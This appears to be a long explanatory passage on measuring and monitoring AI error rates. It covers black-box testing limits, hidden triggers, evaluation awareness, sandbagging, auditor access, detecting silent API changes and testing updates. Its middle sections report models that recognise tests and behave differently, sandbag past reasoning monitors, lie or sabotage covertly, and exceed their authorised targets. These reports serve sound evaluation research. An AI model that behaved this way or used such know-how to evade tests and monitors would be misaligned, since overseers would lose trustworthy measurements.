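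Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition they were told whether each was correct. In that condition, a task with right-or-wrong answers counted as solved after one correct submission, so the score is closer to an attack success rate than to an error rate in use. It is relevant to an attacker who can check whether an exploit works, but not to a patient who can't check medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues still regard their results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they used simple methods and didn't tailor them to each benchmark. They recommend reporting the score as a curve over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

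The software around the model also affects the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that changing only this software raised one Claude Opus model's accuracy on harder research tasks from 56% to 84%. A positive control can show whether the software and budget are good enough together, but testers must keep it up to date. A budget that brings out an older model's full ability may be too small for its successor, and the q₁ measured on the older model would then be too high for the new one.

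## What if a system behaves differently when tested?

Every black-box error rate depends on the assumption that a system responds to a test as it would to the same task in real use. An AI system can break this assumption in three ways. It may fail only when its input contains a rare trigger that the test leaves out. It may notice signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Or it may deliberately do badly on a task it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

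### What can a rare trigger hide?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be about a system with a trigger. The calculation uses four quantities:

- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of real inputs that contain it.
- L is the difference between the system's error rates with and without the trigger.
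- m is the number of test inputs.

The argument compares two systems. System A has no trigger. System B gives exactly the same answers as A unless the trigger is present. If the tester draws inputs at random, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, and in that case A and B produce the same results. But in real use, B's error rate differs from A's by δL. Any estimate that the tester calculates from those results has to serve for both systems, so it must be wrong for at least one. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for one of the two systems is at least:

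(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but in 20% of real ones. System A never fails, and system B fails whenever the trigger is present, so L is 1 and B's real error rate is 20%.

| Random test inputs | Chance that none contains the trigger | Minimum average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 1.8 points |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.25 points |

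These minimums are low estimates, and a tighter calculation doubles them. The rule of three also gives 30,000 as the number of inputs needed for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger.

Srivastava's next result covers adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. To make their choices useless, the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that no answer gives a clue about where to look next. The chance of finding the trigger in m attempts is then at most mε, and the minimum average error is:

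(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L and 1,000 attempts, that is about 0.002 points, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. It is this small because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in real use as in the test, so system B would fail only about once in 10,000 real cases. The adaptive result therefore doesn't show that a skilled red team could miss a large risk.

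Srivastava needs a further assumption from cryptography to show that a trigger can be common in real use and still impossible to find by searching. The assumption is that whoever runs the system holds a secret that testers can't work out with any realistic amount of computing. The system can then fail every time in use, while testers can hardly do better than guess whether it is safe. This could matter if someone had sabotaged a model, but it has little bearing on models that nobody has tampered with. Srivastava accepts that the proofs concern worst cases and don't imply that typical models have such triggers.

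The result for random testing holds even if nobody has sabotaged the system. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. But a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it, so the bound matters mainly for triggers that nobody has thought of. The proof also assumes that system B shows no sign of its fault on any other input, but ordinary faults often affect similar inputs too. Errors on those inputs can help an adaptive tester find the fault.

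The paper also claims that testers can overcome these limits by looking inside the system with a probe, a program that uses a network's internal activity to detect whether the trigger is active. The comparison is unfair, because the proof assumes that this tester has a sample of real inputs and that the black-box tester does not. A black-box tester who could score the system's outputs on about 740 real inputs would know its error rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. By the paper's formula, a tester using a probe that is right 95% of the time would need about 49,000 real inputs.

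The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in most cases. If 10% of inputs contained the trigger and the probe were right 90% of the time, the correction would put system B's error rate on those inputs at 56% instead of the correct 100%.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for some models this reasoning includes statements that they may be in a test.

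In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI tracked this over part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. The share of test runs where its reasoning mentioned the test or its grading rose from 2% to 20.6%. A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, quotes an explanation that this part of the training was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. The increase was therefore not a side effect of teaching the model to pass safety tests.

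Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models probably sometimes recognise one without writing it down, and that outside researchers can read only part of most commercial models' reasoning.

Another method is to ask models to tell tests from real conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the training programme LASR Labs and the UK's AISI. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the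 newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which real conversations are used. Every model rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most natural, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. A tester who ignores this could mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in awareness.

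Developers can also look inside the network for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge that scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of earlier findings, gives about 29% for Mythos Preview, but that figure counts transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

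### Does recognition change the error rate?

Recognising a test biases the error rate only if the system then behaves differently. Let w be the share of test cases that the system takes for tests, and v the share of real cases that it takes for tests. If its error rate is e₁ when it takes a case for a test and e₀ when it doesn't, and the cases are otherwise alike, then:

test error rate − real error rate = (w − v)(e₁ − e₀)

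Suppose a system recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests. If it fails in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 5% of the others, the measured error rate will be 1.8%, while the real rate is 4.6%. If the two failure rates were equal, the test would give the right error rate even if the system recognised every test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which all six models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and were the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better in tests. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

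A likely reason is that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap, because the test cases matched the real ones only approximately and wrong guesses may have been more common in harder cases.

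Experiments that change a single cue give clearer evidence about cause. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work and cover only one task and one added sentence.

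Results across larger groups of models vary widely. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an Indian study in which ten models were given a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, the models followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 points depending on the model. Yet *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1%, and another that found little effect when models mentioned a test in their reasoning. The studies used different models, cues and tasks, so a tester can't apply a correction from one study to another.

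Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety report, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly helping with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case it would wonder about this with real users too. Then v would be about as high as w in the formula, and the bias would be small.

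Until developers know the size of this effect, they can't tell how much of an improvement in a test score is real. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour such as lying and sabotage, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. A year later, OpenAI built a test from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

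cheema complains that Anthropic's 43% has the same gap, because it shows how often awareness of a test shaped a choice but not whether the choice became safer. That criticism seems right. To correct an error rate, a reader needs the difference between e₁ and e₀, and how often a model recognises tests doesn't provide it.

### What if a model does badly on purpose?

Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. The usual positive control, a model that tries its best, can't rule out sandbagging because it shows only that the test can detect the capability in a model that tries. The model under test may not be trying.

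OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests, or "sandbag", without being caught by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding shows that they can miss sandbagging but doesn't show how often the model sandbags without such instructions.

A test score alone can sometimes reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guessed at random would get about 25 right. It would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,300 tests, so a score of ten suggests that the model could identify many of the right answers and avoided them. But a model that deliberately scored 25 would look the same as one that was guessing. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart, so testers need other evidence.

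### Would more realistic tests solve the problem?

If a system can't tell a test from real work, it can't treat them differently. OpenAI therefore replays real tasks in a simulation. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks represent the work of OpenAI's staff much better than an invented test would.

Even in such simulations, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may detect inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses, and that newer models detect more of them. A newer model may therefore recognize a test that older models did not, so testers have to measure again how often each model recognizes the test.

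The best way to check a test is to compare its results with what happens in use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in an earlier series of incidents, and found that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in production. Such agreement is better evidence that a test is valid than realism alone, though in this case it comes from a company assessing its own products.

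Developers can also skip the test and count failures in real use. If a model responds to some real cases as if they were tests, those responses are part of the behaviour they want to measure. But the count comes too late to inform a decision about release, and it leaves out any failure that monitoring misses. Developers also can't use this method for a harm that must not happen even once, because they would have to wait for it to happen.

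### Should auditors see inside the system?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's internal numbers and activity, and train it further. What they call outside-the-box access gives auditors information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

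One argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on their guesses. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently. They can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show, including any it hides during tests (sandbagging). Training records can reveal things that questioning the model can't, such as whether the developer trained it on the test questions.

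*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it works for every kind of model and provides evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but the evidence on test recognition contradicts that guarantee. The rest of the argument holds, because an auditor who found a worrying signal inside a model would still have to show that the signal affects what the model does.

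Internal methods also make mistakes, and testers have to measure how often. Anthropic's 43% is a flagged rate, like the share of outputs that an imperfect judge marks as harmful. If the method caught 80% of the real cases, the true share would be 38% with a false-positive rate of 20%, and 18% with a false-positive rate of 35%. Suppressing a signal can also mislead testers. *Claude Opus 4.6* notes that Anthropic's intervention reduced the model's remarks about tests but had less effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

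To measure these error rates, researchers need cases in which they know whether a model recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker whenever it recognises one. Researchers can compare each answer from an internal method with the marker. As with other positive controls, the planted trait may be easier to detect than a natural one.

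How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. A bank that wants to know how often an assistant misreads customers' questions can probably rely on black-box tests with real questions. A developer who claims that a model can't help build a weapon, or won't sabotage its operator, should have to give auditors more than black-box access, because an unsafe model that recognised the test could also pass it.

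Some auditors are now getting more access. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks there checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

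## How can outsiders detect that a system has changed?

A company can change an AI system without telling its users. Most customers use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and answer requests sent through an application programming interface (API). They can see the model's name and its answers, but not the software that produces those answers.

Four kinds of change can make an old error rate wrong. The real cases in the table come from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), but the bank is a made-up example.

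| What changes | Example | Does the version name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | In January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one | Usually, but not in this case |
| Instructions, tools or safeguards | The standing instructions of the chatbot Grok on X changed in three incidents in 2025, because of rogue employees or bad updates | No |
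| Serving software or numerical precision | Infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and went unnoticed for weeks | No |
| Users or inputs | A bank opens its assistant to customers with disputed payments | No |

A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" identifies only the model. Providers typically use such names to signal that the model will stay the same, but customers have had no practical way to check, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Together AI did record its switch in a public changelog.

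In the best-known early study of changing behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

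Critics objected that some of the other declines in the study came from how the answers were formatted. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring counted such code as not directly executable even if it was correct. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but formatting still complicates newer methods of detecting change.

### Comparing two sets of answers

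A tester can look for a change without knowing the right answers. They collect answers to the same prompts at two times, or from two providers, and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. Because model outputs are partly random, the two sets will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In their version, the similarity of two answers depends on how many positions in the text match:

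squared discrepancy = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same month match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different months match at 15. The squared discrepancy is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15), or 10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the discrepancy and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 10 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. Statisticians call this a permutation test.

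The method needs only the text of the answers, but it often misses small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on quantized models, whose numbers are stored less precisely to save money. For smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. They also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider.

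Trivial differences can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it reported a difference in every trial for one provider's copy of a Mistral model. The provider's answers lacked a space at the beginning, so the characters no longer lined up. After the researchers restored the space, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

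### Checking every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester averages each token's log-probability over ten requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages with those from ten earlier requests. A meaningless prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantization typically changes weights throughout the model.

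The drawback is that log-probabilities are often unavailable. The researchers reached 710 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) through the gateway OpenRouter, and only 23% returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoid this requirement with border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens tie for the highest score. If one token's score exceeds the other's by d, and the sampling temperature is T, the model picks the higher-scoring token with probability:

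1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens tie, each appears half the time. Suppose an update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, the model would give the same token before and after the update.

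To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce different answers. Rounding and variation between requests create many exact ties in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

At each later check, the tester sends each of five border inputs three times and compares the results with 50 earlier answers to the same input. Even if the system hasn't changed, three answers to an evenly tied input will all be the same 25% of the time. If the inputs are independent, this will happen on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks.

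Both teams tested their methods on TinyChange, a benchmark of small deliberate alterations to open models, such as a few steps of fine-tuning. The last column shows the chance that a method assigns a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
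| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Border inputs | Text, at the lowest temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input score comes from nine models and the other scores come from five, so the small gap between the last two rows means little. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so collecting ten requests takes ten hours.

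Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be more stable. They found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

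None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two refused to give details and two didn't reply. So nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were false alarms, or how many smaller changes the researchers' strict threshold missed. The border-input study has slightly better evidence. It found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one of these changes matched Together AI's changelog entry about the Mistral model.

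Providers can make these checks harder, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out one-token requests there.

### Is this the model the provider advertises?

A customer with no earlier answers needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. In the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, testers run that copy themselves, so the method works only for models with published weights. It has four steps:

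1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations, and get one answer to each from the provider and 100 from the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how highly the local copy ranked each token in it.
3. For each prompt, find the provider's position among the 100 local scores.
4. Test whether the 100 positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest, as they should be if the models are the same.

Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent a share of requests to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from zero to 100%. The average was 86% to 90% when the substitute had hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and 39% to 64% when it was quantized to 4 bits. For two of the three models quantized to 8 bits, the average was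 about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Resellers also offer models whose weights are secret, and they can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an audit that needs only a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. The auditor asks the reseller's model to make five simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list, 50 times each. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the auditor can check for a substitution by comparing the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the trusted endpoint.

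A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two endpoints behave identically. The auditor then combines the five p-values:

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If four questions give a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough to flag the reseller at the usual 5% threshold.

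The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models under controlled conditions rather than on live resellers. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

A flag doesn't prove that a reseller has substituted the model. When the researchers kept the same model but slightly changed its settings or instructions, the audit still flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to 31% of the time. With large changes, it flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. A reseller that recognises the five questions could also evade the audit by sending them to the genuine model and using a different model for everything else.

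### Why a detected change may not matter

All these methods detect changes in output, but many such changes don't affect the error rate. The update that changed a token's probability on a border input from 50% to 99.995% would change the probability of choosing one of two tokens over the other by at most a quarter of a percentage point at a temperature of 1. On one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

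The error rate can also rise without an alarm. For example, if a provider removes a filter that acts only on chemistry questions, the reply to "x" will stay the same. An alarm is a good reason to measure the error rate again, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed.

Even a system that never changes can become less accurate. If calls about disputed payments, which the bank's assistant handles badly, grow from 60% to 80% of the total, its error rate will rise from 12.4% to 16.2%. Correct answers can change too. If the bank shortens its deadline for disputes from 90 days to 60, an assistant that keeps answering 90 will be wrong every time. Users may also adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs or find new uses for it (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*).

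Regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions whose answers are still correct can help a customer tell whether the system or its inputs have changed. If errors increase in real use but not on the fixed set, the inputs have probably changed. If errors increase on both, the system probably has. But regular testing can be expensive. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

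### Monitoring errors in use

Outsiders can track a system's error rate directly by having people check a random sample of real outputs every day, though usually only for their own use of the system, since they can't see other customers' requests. They can then plot each day's error count on a control chart, which raises an alarm when the count reaches a fixed limit.

Suppose a company checks 200 random outputs a day from a system with a 1% error rate, so it expects two errors a day. The table shows how the choice of limit affects false alarms and the average time to an alarm after the error rate rises.

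| Errors that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to alarm if the rate rises to 2% | Average time to alarm if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 days | 2.7 days | 1.4 days |
| 6 | 62 days | 4.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 7 | 233 days | 9.2 days | 2.5 days |
| 8 | 2.7 years | 20 days | 3.9 days |

If the system gives 100,000 answers a day, a rise in its error rate from 1% to 2% causes 1,000 extra errors a day. With a limit of seven, the system would make about 9,200 extra errors before the alarm. A limit of five would reduce that to about 2,700, but staff would have to investigate a false alarm every three weeks.

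The company can do better by adding up evidence over several days. It could use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that dates from 1954. Each day, it would add that day's errors minus three to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it fell below zero. An alarm at a total of six would detect a rise to 2% in 6.2 days on average, with 435 days between false alarms. A daily limit of seven would take longer to detect the rise and would give false alarms more often. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that CUSUM charts could improve their own method.

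Any control chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An anytime-valid score, like the one that lets auditors stop whenever they want, can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. But it often takes longer to detect a real change, because months of good results push the score far down and it has to rise again before it can trigger an alarm.

None of these charts works well for rare harms. If the error rate were 1 in 10,000, checking 200 outputs a day would turn up one error every 50 days on average, and the rate could double without anyone noticing for months.

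*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports that many organisations lack the information such a chart requires. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked how to establish a baseline for normal performance (the 1% in the example above) and how large a deviation should prompt action (the limit of seven). Correct labels for real outputs often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist, and participants found drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance) hard to detect.

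Rao and colleagues also found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another warned that users ignore automated feedback requests unless they are unhappy, so complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. The report lists what practitioners and researchers consider missing but doesn't measure how common each problem is.

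Companies already have some of the missing information. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see inside the models they build on. Outsiders would need far less testing to detect changes if providers published every one, but workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary.

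## What should be retested after an update?

When a provider announces an update, or a customer detects one, someone has to decide whether the old error rate still applies. They can partly answer this without knowing the correct answers, by giving both versions the same inputs and counting how often their outputs differ.

Wherever the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. The new version can therefore make an extra error only on an input where they disagree. In the worst case, the old version was right on all of those inputs and the new one is wrong on all of them, so:

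new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of inputs on which the versions disagree

| Disagreement | Highest new rate if the old one was 5% | Highest new rate if the old one was 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 6% | 11 in 1,000 |
| 4% | 9% | 41 in 1,000 |

An update that changes 1% of a system's answers can raise a 5% error rate to at most 6%, so the earlier claim is still usable. The same update could raise an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000, which makes the earlier claim unusable. To establish that this rate is still below 2 in 1,000, the tester would have to show that the two versions disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. At 95% confidence, this takes 2,995 inputs without a disagreement.

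Both figures on the right of the formula are estimates. If the versions disagree on 50 of 5,000 random inputs, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 1.3%. If the corresponding limit for the old error rate is 5%, the tester can be at least 95% confident that the new error rate is below about 6.3%.

### When does the bound work?

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves the bound for any scoring rule that depends only on the answer and the ground truth, but excludes open-ended text scored by a judge. Two versions of a chatbot will word nearly every long reply differently, so they would count as disagreeing almost all the time even if both were always right.

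Randomness causes a similar problem. If a system has a 5% chance of error on every question, then in two runs of the same version, one run will be right and the other wrong on about 9.5% of questions. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

The inputs must also come from the same mix used to measure the old rate, and an overall bound may not hold within a small group. If the versions disagree on 1% of inputs, those disagreements could all fall in a group that makes up 2% of use, which would mean half of that group's answers had changed. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found this kind of clustering when it tested language models on separate linguistic skills, with 500 cases each. A model tended to pass or fail almost all the cases for one skill.

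### Labelling only the disagreements

When the bound is too loose, people can check the answers on which the versions disagree. The other inputs cancel out, so the change in the error rate is:

(newly wrong answers − newly right answers) / all inputs

In Balachandran's method, the team first checks whether the disagreement rate alone is low enough to approve the update. If it isn't, people label a sample of the disagreements, using an anytime-valid interval so they can stop as soon as the result is clear. The result will be biased if the choice of which disagreements to label depends on whether the answer was wrong, as when a team picks the cases users complained about.

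He replayed the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It approved 56% of harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every sampled input. Judging an update by its type can mislead engineers. Two common ways of compressing a model hardly changed its accuracy, but a third, which an engineer might assume was equally safe, cut it by a median of 14 percentage points.

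This is a preprint by one independent researcher. Most of the models were small classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters and sorted text by sentiment. The savings may therefore be smaller for today's chatbots and agents.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can easily miss a real difference between two versions, so、finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that an update is safe, though developers often conclude that it does. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the error rate, and starts from the null hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least that much. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that this test suits a replacement that is cheaper or simpler and only has to be about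 as accurate.

In a paired test, the new version passes if the 95% upper bound on the increase in its error rate is below the margin. Here are three invented results with a margin of one percentage point, where one version is right and the other wrong on 4% of the questions in each.

| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Increase in error rate | Upper bound | p-value for a difference (McNemar) | Passes? |
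|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 points | 4.3 points | 0.29 | no |
| 2,500 | 52 | 48 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.76 | yes |
| 20,000 | 440 | 360 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.005 | yes |

In the first test, the difference isn't significant, but the new version could easily be four points worse. In the third, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin.

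For a one-sided 5% risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin δ, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, the required number of questions is about:

n = 6.18 × d / δ²

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, and 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². With d at 4% and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 2,470 questions. If the tester can see where the two versions' answers differ, people need to check only those questions, about 100 in all. If the versions were tested on separate sets of questions and both had an error rate of 5%, each set would need about 5,900 questions, and people would have to check every answer.

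A margin of one percentage point is too wide for a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000, because it would allow the rate to rise to 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. With a margin of half the old rate and d at 0.1%, the test needs about 24,700 questions.

A tester who switches to a new judge should also use it to rescore the old version's answers before comparing the two versions, because changing the judge can change the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders. In all five pairs, the newer model differed from the older one in how severely it graded. For one pair of Llama models, the change in agreement (measured by a version of Cohen's kappa) had a 90% interval from −0.013 to 0.030, which includes zero but was too wide to establish equivalence.

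A non-inferiority test also doesn't show which answers changed. In the third row of the table, 440 answers that used to be right are now wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these negative flips. They matter to a customer who has learned which tasks to trust the old version with, even if the average hardly changes.

### Small declines add up

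Each version that passes becomes the standard against which the next is tested. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by 0.9 percentage points, all ten pass a test that allows an increase of up to one point, but together they raise the error rate from 5% to 14%. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

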